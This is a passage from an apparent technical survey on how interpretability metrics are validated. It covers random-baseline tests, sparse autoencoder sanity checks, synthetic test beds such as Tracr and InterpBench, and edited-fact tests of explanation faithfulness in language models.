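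The pairs may also have favoured some metrics. One of the six versions, word omission, scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls without it, which is almost how comprehensiveness works. On those pairs, a high diagnosticity partly shows that two similar calculations agree. The random scores were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real attributions have a few high scores and many low ones. This doesn't affect comprehensiveness, which uses only how the words rank, but it could affect monotonicity and correlation, which use the scores themselves. Shuffling the genuine scores among the words would have removed the difference.

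Hedström and colleagues extended the approach in a procedure called MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. A metric's scores should barely change when the noise leaves the prediction the same, and should change markedly when the noise alters it. None of the ten metrics they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scored the maximum of 1. Pixel flipping averaged 0.70, and faithfulness correlation, another faithfulness metric, averaged 0.48.

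### Features found in untrained networks

Researchers have used similar controls on the metrics for sparse autoencoders. The most common is the *auto-interpretability score*. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label, such as "expressions of time". A language model then uses the label to predict whether new passages activate the feature. The score measures how often these predictions are correct.

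In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and separate SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they also took the trained models and replaced the vector representing each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

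In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models found that the score separated the two well. So the metric's failure is worst in the larger models that people most want to understand.

It is a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the network learned something. A feature in a random network may activate on the word "Tuesday" and nowhere else. The label "the word Tuesday" is then true, and deserves a high score as a description of when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues make a similar point, that a random network still does a basic kind of computation and an SAE may interpret that computation faithfully.

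They suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in language. Each word has its own vector and most words are rare, so only a few of many possible signals are present at any moment. SAEs are designed to find this kind of pattern. Multiplying the vectors by a random matrix preserves it, and in their small experiments a random network sometimes strengthened it. The control removed the pattern by giving the same word a different vector each time, which would explain its low score. They leave open which of these effects matters most.

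*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. Using only the word vectors, they explained about 45 per cent of the variation. After those vectors had passed through every layer with random weights, the probes still explained about 38 per cent. A researcher who compared this with guessing would conclude that the random layers encoded geography. At the end of the network, the trained layers' advantage over the random ones was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

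Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract ideas, while in random models the features stayed tied to one word or a few. The auto-interpretability score did not reflect this important difference.

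### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAE metrics in two ways. First, they made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could tell when a high-scoring SAE was wrong. Then they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts, using activations from a real language model.

Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 directions, with varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had every advantage, including the correct dictionary size (3,200 features) and the correct target for how many features are active at a time (20). The metric under test was *explained variance*, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing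 the average.

In the more realistic setting, some features were common and most were rare. Four popular SAE designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, roughly five times as many as each of the other three. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all the features they found were the most common ones.

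In the simpler setting, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active features for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

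This is strong evidence that high explained variance does not certify that an SAE has found the right features. Whether the metric can rank SAEs is a separate question, and some of the same study's results are kinder to it. On another artificial benchmark, with correlated features, the four designs came out as follows when each used 20 active features:

| Design | Explained variance | Average closeness to the true features (1 = identical) |
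|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here explained variance ranked all four designs correctly. With 100 active features, it ranked two nearly equal designs in the wrong order. Four designs are too few to establish much, but a metric that can't show whether an explanation is correct can still be useful for comparisons.

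Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which has a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained one version with the decoder fixed at random directions, one with the encoder fixed at random weights, and one whose decoder directions could move only slightly from random starting points. They trained everything else as usual. If the metrics detect meaningful features, the ordinary SAE should score much higher than the other three.

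The best handicapped version scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On *sparse probing*, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on *causal editing*, which swaps feature values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. After the swap, the model should place Paris in Japan but still respond that people there speak French.

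These headline figures take the best handicapped version separately for each metric. The results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, show how much the versions differed:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

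No handicapped version matched the ordinary SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests covering two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of a Llama model, with three training runs each. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The metrics therefore usually ranked the SAEs correctly, but the margins were often small, and someone who saw only a probing score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that it came from random directions.

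The editing results outside the middle layer of Gemma are hard to interpret. The score averages two measures, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and the handicapped ones 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, one handicapped SAE that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485, and its ordinary counterpart scored 0.527. The versions may have scored alike here because none of them could edit the model.

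A defender of the metrics can also reply that the handicapped SAEs were not wholly false explanations, because half of each was trained. When the decoder was fixed, the encoder still learned when to activate each feature by training on 500 million words and word fragments. The fixed directions in the table were not uniformly random either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the overall statistics of real activations.

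The version with a decoder kept near its random start had the most freedom. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never lie within reach of any of the 73,728 directions. That is correct for an exact match, but a direction can also lean towards a feature. If a feature is at right angles to the starting point, the SAE can learn the direction

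0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (true feature)

This satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this version could learn a good deal about the model, and its high scores are less surprising than they would be if its directions were fully random. A tighter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

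Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three handicapped versions as baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap in scores on each metric. This is sensible because the gap is more informative than the new design's score alone, even if the baselines are partly right.

However, they seem to go too far in concluding that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setting was simplified. Their evidence is that handicapped TopK SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones on Gemma. But if these metrics cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, close scores on Gemma don't show that TopK missed them.

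### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A metric that cannot tell a serious explanation from noise is not fit for choosing between two serious ones, so failing the test is evidence against it. A good metric could still fail if the false explanation was partly true, as with random networks and handicapped SAEs, or if the serious explanation was no better than noise, in which case the metric was right to score them equally. Repeating the test with several explanation methods and several kinds of false explanation makes both possibilities less likely. A metric that fails every time could still be good only if all the methods are worthless or all the false explanations are partly true.

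Passing this test shows much less than failing it. Suppose random explanations deserve a score of 0.05 and serious ones about 0.30, and the metric's errors can be as large as 0.10 in either direction. The metric will score every serious explanation above every random one. But if two serious explanations deserve 0.29 and 0.31, it will rank them little better than chance. A metric can therefore reject random explanations 95 per cent of the time, or even always, and still be no help to someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients.

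The results of Chan and colleagues show some sign of this. With the CNN on short film reviews, sufficiency scored the real attribution above the random one in 72 per cent of pairs, and the fraction-of-words metric did so in 64 per cent. Yet on the same model and dataset, these two metrics conflicted over the sentence about a cop story, where each ranked first the method that the other ranked last. This is only one sentence, but both metrics can beat chance against random attributions and still conflict when used to choose between real methods.

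A metric can pass this test without measuring faithfulness. Random explanations are implausible as well as unfaithful, so a metric can give them low scores for either reason. For example, a metric could count how many of the highlighted words appear in a dictionary of emotional language. It would usually score an attribution that highlights "great" and "boring" above a random one that highlights "the" and "of", without ever running the model.

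False explanations would make a better test if they looked more like serious ones. For example, a researcher could use the real attribution for the same review from a different model, or an explanation of a partly trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends partly trained networks as one of several comparisons, each answering a different question, and calls ruling out purely random results "a low bar". But the more a false explanation resembles a serious one, the harder it is to be sure that it is false. Two models trained on the same reviews, for example, may well rely on the same words. To make a convincing explanation that is certainly wrong, a researcher needs to know something about what the model computes, for instance because they edited one of its stored facts or built the whole network themselves.

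## Testing metrics on networks built with a known mechanism

Someone who builds a network can choose its true explanation in advance. They can then test a metric by using it to score that explanation and some worse ones, and counting how often the true one gets the better score. This measures diagnosticity as originally defined, without assuming that an attribution method is better than random numbers.

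Networks whose mechanism is known with more certainty are usually less realistic. If a person chose every weight, the mechanism is certain, but the network looks nothing like a real one. An ordinary trained network is realistic, but it may have learned a different mechanism from the one its builder intended.

### Synthetic data and a trained model

The data is the easiest thing to build. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They trained four networks to name the shape. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The networks were correct about 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the true explanation.

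Domeniconi and colleagues then ran ten attribution methods and checked which metrics gave high scores to the maps closest to the truth. Average Drop, a popular metric that keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the model's confidence falls, had the lowest correlation with closeness to the truth. Its obvious flaw is that a map highlighting the whole image causes no drop and gets the best possible score. The study's own metric, ARCC, did best. One component of ARCC rewards small maps, which may account for some of its lead, since the true region here is always a single shape. On a second dataset, ARCC did about as well as an older metric called ROAD.

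High accuracy shows that the networks used something about the shapes, but they may have used only the corners. In that case, a map that highlighted just the corners would be faithful but score poorly. The networks may also have used the background. A network finds an edge by comparing the pixels on either side of it, so pixels just outside the shape can act as suppressors, like x2 in the earlier two-input model.

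In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, training two kinds of image network on shapes with uninformative backgrounds. In a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbourhoods, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell inside the shape. In a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, the figure was about 70 per cent. Either the attribution methods work less well on vision transformers, or the transformer used the background. The data are consistent with both explanations, though Lee and colleagues lean towards the second.

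One solution is to measure what the trained model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from an artificial dataset of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. They define the true importance of a part as

importance = output(whole bird) − output(bird without that part)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such birds before. The study applies the same idea to silhouettes of the birds, to time series traced from their outlines, and to small tables of numbers. It scores nine attribution methods by their similarity to the truth, with 1 being a perfect match. The best score was 0.38 on silhouettes, 0.52 on time series and 0.98 on tables.

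The plain gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient is almost the same quantity as the ground truth. In the tables, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one hundredth of its range, and a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Integrated gradients scored only 0.64, but it compares the input with a table of zeros, so it measures something different from the ground truth.

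The choice of similarity measure also mattered. LIME came last on silhouettes by the main measure but first by another, which checks whether high scores fall on the important pixels. So even when researchers know the true explanation, they have to choose how to measure an explanation's closeness to it.

This framework is more useful for comparing attribution methods than for validating metrics. Its ground-truth importances are deletion scores, so a metric like comprehensiveness would score well partly because it measures nearly the same thing. It would also miss the same redundant parts. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the model to recognise a bird, removing just one of them barely changes the output, so both get an importance near zero.

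### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and anyone can see which tests it used. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained trees on images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number that depended on how many of each shape an image contained. Each test checked the brightness of one pixel.

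The study used the pixels that the tree consulted to reach an output as the true explanation of that output. It weighted each pixel by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples were where the tree consulted it. It then scored these explanations with four metrics on 2,000 new images, first with black backgrounds and then, using a second tree, with textured ones.

| Metric | Expected score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
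|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They may be right, but the scores they expect are questionable. We know which pixels the tree consulted, but their weights are uncertain. The weights come from impurity, which summarises the training data, whereas the metrics test how the output for one image responds to changes. A pixel can have a high weight even if changing it would send this image to a different branch with the same answer. Region Perturbation depends on how much the output moves as parts of the image change, which varies from model to model, so it isn't clear why a perfect explanation should score exactly 1.

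The study also scored only true explanations. A metric that gave true explanations 0.22 and all others 0.05 would fail this test, even though it would be excellent at telling them apart. Scoring false explanations of the same trees is easy and would show whether the tested metrics can do this.

The drop between the two columns is better evidence against the metrics. The explanations came from the same procedure both times, so a metric that measured only faithfulness should have given similar scores. Three of the four scores got much worse, while Region Perturbation's barely changed. As with comprehensiveness, the likely cause is that blacking out part of a textured background produces a kind of image the tree never saw in training, whereas blacking out part of a black background leaves an ordinary image. A few images also account for much of Infidelity's huge average, with the worst, at 47.8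 billion, contributing more than a quarter of it.

### Networks with weights set by hand

A neural network can be transparent if someone chooses its weights by hand. XAI-Units is a collection of small networks made this way, each paired with artificial data and built to have one awkward behaviour. The networks are similar to the "unit tests" programmers use, which are short tests that each check one thing in a piece of software.

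One network depends on features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as heart rate. A method that multiplies each input by its gradient must give such a feature an importance of zero whenever its value is zero. This method had an error of 11.9 on the test, while several other methods had none. The tests also revealed a mistake in Captum, a popular software library, which applied one step of the DeepLIFT method in the wrong place. Correcting it reduced the error on one test from 62.9 to zero. Without a known answer, the faulty scores could easily have been mistaken for a property of the model.

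Another test uses features that cancel each other. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is well, but not if they have just taken a drug that lowers fever. Three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network. On networks that had learned the same task through ordinary training, two had an error of about 0.06 and the third had an error of 0.11.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the cancellation in the hand-set network switches off a hidden unit completely, so its gradient is zero and the methods detect nothing. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which stay on. The trained networks made some prediction errors, so their true attributions are less certain. But if the suggestion is right, the hand-set network was the harder test because of how its builders happened to wire it.

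Knowing all of a network's weights does not determine how much of the output to attribute to each input. Suppose a network outputs 1 if A or B is true, and both are true. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it to 0. XAI-Units calculates most of its true scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero, and a different baseline would give different scores. A circuit avoids this problem because the explanation is the mechanism itself, not scores derived from it.

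### Compiling a program into a transformer

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a machine. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations act on each position in a text separately, as the network's MLP layers do, and others gather information from several positions, as attention heads do.

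Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". (A token is a word or a piece of one, or here a single letter.) It needs two variables:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = the average of is_x over all positions up to this one

For the input "xacx", the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
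| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which variable depends on which. Here the tokens determine is_x, and is_x determines frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. An MLP layer computes is_x, and an attention head computes frac_prevs by giving equal weight to every position so far.
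4. It assigns these parts to layers in the right order. The model has to alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the first and last of its four layers do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This model's list has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.
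6. It writes out the weights.

The true circuit is therefore one MLP layer and one attention head, and the role of each is known. A metric is wrong if it ranks a circuit without the MLP layer above the true one.

The resulting model is clearly different from a trained one. It stores each variable separately, whereas trained networks tend to store many features in overlapping directions. Most of its weights and activations are exactly zero. It also lacks layer normalisation, a rescaling step in nearly all real transformers, and it performs only one task.

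Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more natural by training a compression of the residual stream. The "x" counter still worked when compressed from 14 numbers to 6, and in a version with 8, the compression had discarded the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. For a second program, which sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each number's target position as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. A little training had made the model more realistic but had also changed the mechanism that the test was supposed to rely on.

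### Training a network to follow a circuit

For their benchmark InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues train a new, larger transformer to copy both the answers and the internal steps of a compiled model. Each component of the compiled model's circuit has a counterpart in the new network, which also has extra components with no assigned role.

The "x" counter is one of the tasks. Suppose the network is processing "xacx", and a second input is "xxxa". At the last position, the correct answers are 1/2 and 3/4. Training applies three penalties, or losses:

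- **Behaviour loss.** The network processes "xacx" normally. The penalty grows as its output moves away from 1/2.
- **Interchange loss.** Both models process "xacx", but the component that computes is_x takes the activation it would have on "xxxa". The compiled model now outputs 3/4. The new network pays a penalty unless it does the same.
- **Strictness loss.** The network processes "xacx", but a component outside the circuit takes its activation from "xxxa". The penalty grows if the output moves away from 1/2.

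An earlier training method used only the first two losses. Networks trained that way can pass every swap inside the circuit even when components outside it also affect the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice. The strictness loss discourages these outside effects. Training continued until the main models passed both kinds of swap every time on separate validation data.

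The benchmark has 86 models. The circuits in 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the other model follows the simplified "Mary and John" circuit. Gupta and colleagues also checked the full "Mary and John" circuit, which people had worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small, and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it.

A 2024 study compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 networks with known mechanisms. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components to keep. ACDC was better than subnetwork probing at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers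 had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection, did poorly. A refined version that averages several gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

### How researchers have used the benchmark since

The best-known successor is a public leaderboard for interpretability methods, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up. It covers four tasks, including "Mary and John" and school science questions, and four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits of those models, so the leaderboard scores circuits by how much of the model's performance they preserve:

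f = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer to an altered question. If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and the empty circuit scores 0, then f is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that people used this number for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help the model perform well, and others wanted everything that affects its behaviour, including harmful components. A circuit that leaves out the harmful components can outperform the full model, for example with an f of 1.2. MIB therefore reports two metrics, each combining results over many circuit sizes. On the first, a higher f is better, so 1.2 is better than 1. The second measures the distance from 1, so 1.2 is as bad as 0.8.

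MIB also includes a fifth model, trained with InterpBench's method to follow a known "Mary and John" circuit. It is the only model on the leaderboard where MIB can check a method's circuit against a known one, by directly counting correct and incorrect connections. Overall, methods that estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved circuit-finding by combining several methods or dropping components whose effects were unstable.

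Other papers have used InterpBench more directly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new, faster method on 16 of the models and found that the method matched the refined version of edge attribution patching on 11. Missing connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of the errors for all three methods in the comparison, and no one could have measured that share without knowing the full circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labelled the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits so that researchers can also check written explanations of what each component does. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) had to add models because the benchmark was too small to train a circuit-finding method on.

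These studies evaluate methods that produce explanations, but in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics themselves. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench models and swapped some connections for others to make altered versions of the same size. They then scored each version with a faithfulness metric, which replaces all signals from outside the circuit and compares the resulting output with the full model's.

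Geng and colleagues judged which of two circuits was better by running both on new prompts and counting how often each matched the full model's answer. The table shows how often the metric preferred the worse of two altered circuits.

| What replaced the outside signals | Lowest rate among the ten models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Average activations | 1.1% | 21.6% |
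| Zeros | 8.4% | 70.2% |

Replacing activations with those from other prompts worked fairly well, with an error rate below 5 per cent in nine of the ten models. Replacing them with zeros often worked very badly. An error rate of 70 per cent means the metric's diagnosticity is below 0.3, if agreement with the full model is the right standard. The mistakes were also large. In one of the two worst models, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 55 percentage points less often, on average, than the lower-scoring one.

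In another model, the metric never ranked an altered circuit above the known one, but with zero ablation it ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher 18 per cent of the time. Search methods rarely find the exact circuit and mostly have to choose between imperfect ones, so a test that only compares altered circuits with the known one can make a metric look more useful than it is.

### Where the regress returns

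Geng and colleagues knew the true circuits but judged their candidates by behaviour. To run a circuit on new prompts, they also had to replace the missing signals, and they used activations from other prompts. The first row of the table therefore compares two scores based on the same kind of replacement, which favours the metric in that row. The third row partly measures disagreement between two kinds of replacement. Candidates tended to match the model less well when more of the known circuit was missing, which supports judging them by behaviour, but a score based on overlap with the known circuit would have been more independent.

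Whether a known circuit appears correct depends on how it is tested. InterpBench uses interchange interventions both to train its networks and to check that the training worked. In that check, components outside the circuit have almost no effect on the output, and the same is true when their activations are replaced with an average. Gupta and colleagues got different results when they set activations to zero. In one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time. In another, zeroing the circuit's own components had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed a tenth of the outputs.

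The strictness loss can be zero even when later layers rely on a component outside the circuit. Suppose such a component always outputs 5, whatever the input. Swapping its activation for the one on another input replaces 5 with 5, so the loss is zero. Setting the activation to zero, however, removes a value that later layers may rely on. Gupta and colleagues say that an effect from zeroing may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but also that many researchers distrust zeroing. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether a constant contribution counts as part of the mechanism. Certifying a benchmark by swaps assumes that it doesn't, so the benchmark will favour metrics that use swaps over metrics that use zeros.

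Training also swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time, whereas faithfulness metrics for circuits usually replace all of them together. On the "x" counter, ablating everything outside the circuit at once left only 29 per cent of outputs within 0.1 of their original values, and 84 per cent within 0.25. These errors are large, since the output is a fraction between 0 and 1. A good metric might correctly show that this circuit alone doesn't accurately reproduce the network's outputs.

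Connections pose a similar problem, because the interventions verify the components but the 2024 comparison scored methods on the connections between them. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the connections listed in the benchmark could lose part of what the components contribute, so they kept every outgoing connection.

The evidence that InterpBench models are realistic is also partly circular. Gupta and colleagues compared their weights with those of ordinary trained models and found similar distributions. They also ran ACDC on both kinds of model, removed the parts it rejected, and found that accuracy fell in similar ways. But ACDC is one of the methods the benchmark ranks. Its similar behavior on both kinds of model is a reason to trust the benchmark's ranking of ACDC, but less of a reason to trust its ranking of methods that work differently.

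Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, which both depend on gradients, did badly. ACDC, which doesn't use gradients, clearly won in 2024, but the way the models were trained may have helped it. The refined gradient method still did reasonably well.

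Finally, training a network to follow one circuit doesn't rule out others that pass the same tests, like those in the small XOR networks.

### When a verdict carries over

Researchers use test beds to learn about models that were not built with a known mechanism. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar" rather than a full validation. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in their small models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

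A method's failure on a test network implies that it will fail on real models only if the test network is easier in every way that matters to the method. Small models with one task look easier than large ones with thousands, but the cancelling features in XAI-Units are an apparent counterexample, since gradient methods did worse on the simple hand-set network than on trained ones. InterpBench's small gradients may be another. Decision trees are an extreme case, because a tree's output moves in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attribution would fail on every tree no matter how well it worked on neural networks. Similarly, the failure of sparse autoencoders to recover artificial features matters only if real features are at least as hard to find.

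When a metric fails on one of these networks, it is important to find out why. A metric that fails when two inputs do the same job will probably have trouble with language models too, because they contain a lot of redundancy, but a failure caused by an oddity in the test network's weights may not matter for other networks.

A metric can also succeed on a test bed and still mislead elsewhere, because the test bed can remove what makes the metric unreliable. The networks trained on birds with missing parts have learned to handle missing parts, so a deletion metric could do very well on them and still mislead on a film-review model that was never trained on text like "I this movie. The". In a hand-set network that adds up its inputs, deleting an input removes exactly its contribution, so a deletion metric cannot go wrong. InterpBench's strictness loss trains the components outside the circuit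 not to affect the output. In a large language model, the same component may serve many tasks, and replacing the activations of one outside the circuit can disturb those inside it.

To infer from a metric's success on a test network that it will work on a real model, researchers must also show which properties of the test network the metric relied on and that the real model has them. The test result establishes neither, but neither requires knowing the true explanation of the real model. For example, researchers can measure how large the model's gradients are, whether its confidence behaves strangely on inputs with missing words, or how many tasks use a given component. If checking such properties is enough, the regress of validations gets shorter, though the metric may always depend on a property nobody thought to check.

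Varying one property of a test bed at a time would help show whether a metric's results apply to real models. The decision-tree study did something close to this when it changed the backgrounds from black to textured, and the scores of three metrics deteriorated sharply. XAI-Units does it by pairing its hand-set networks with trained ones. If a metric keeps ranking explanations correctly as the test bed becomes more like a real model, applying it to the real model requires less extrapolation. A good result on one compiled program doesn't show how quickly the metric's performance declines with realism.

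*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. Recovering a known truth in a realistic artificial setting is evidence at the fourth level, and Sanchez and Yu want methods to be tested on at least dozens of varied tasks. The fifth level requires a prediction that holds up in a new real-world experiment. InterpBench has enough models for dozens of tests, but each model carries out only one small algorithm. A model that also writes essays and answers questions has to come from ordinary training, and researchers can at most add something known to it afterwards.

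## Planting a known fact or behaviour in a real language model

Anyone who deliberately changes a language model knows at least one true thing about it. If a researcher trains a model to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military, they know what the habit is and what triggers it, although they know no more than before about how the model does arithmetic or writes essays. A test based on such a change has three steps:

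1. Change one thing in a trained model, either by editing a fact or by training in a behaviour.
2. Check that the change took effect and that little else changed.
3. See whether a faithfulness metric prefers an explanation that gets the change right to one that gets it wrong, or whether an interpretability tool leads an investigator to the change.

Models with planted behaviours are known as *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

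We know only part of the truth about the model. A tool that never mentions submarines has missed something. If a tool reports a habit of flattery, though, the report may be right or wrong, since the model could have picked up that habit in its ordinary training.

### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava used edited facts to test metrics for written explanations. In their example, one copy of a model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another is edited to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore true of the first copy and false of the second.

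A good metric, applied to the Berlin copy, should score the Berlin explanation above the London one. *Causal diagnosticity* is the fraction of such pairs that the metric ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. The two explanations have the same form and are equally implausible to a human reader, so a metric can't do well just by giving plausible explanations higher scores, as it could when the false explanation was random.

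Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this principle:

- **Fact-checking** uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy** asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" something. It can answer "France" because Paris is the capital or merely because Paris is a French city, and the edit removes the first reason.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
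- **Multi-hop reasoning** asks questions that need several facts, such as whether one actor has more children than another, and edits a fact without changing the answer.

They tested six metrics on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it can score both an explanation given after the answer and reasoning written before it. Each cell lists the Qwen result first, then the Gemma result.

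| Metric | What earns a high score | Fact-checking | Counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Confidence falls when dots replace the explanation | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Early Answering | Confidence falls when the explanation is cut short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Adding Mistakes | Confidence falls when a word is swapped for its opposite | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
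| Paraphrasing | Confidence holds up when the explanation is reworded | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
| CC-SHAP (before the answer) | The same input words matter to answer and explanation | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
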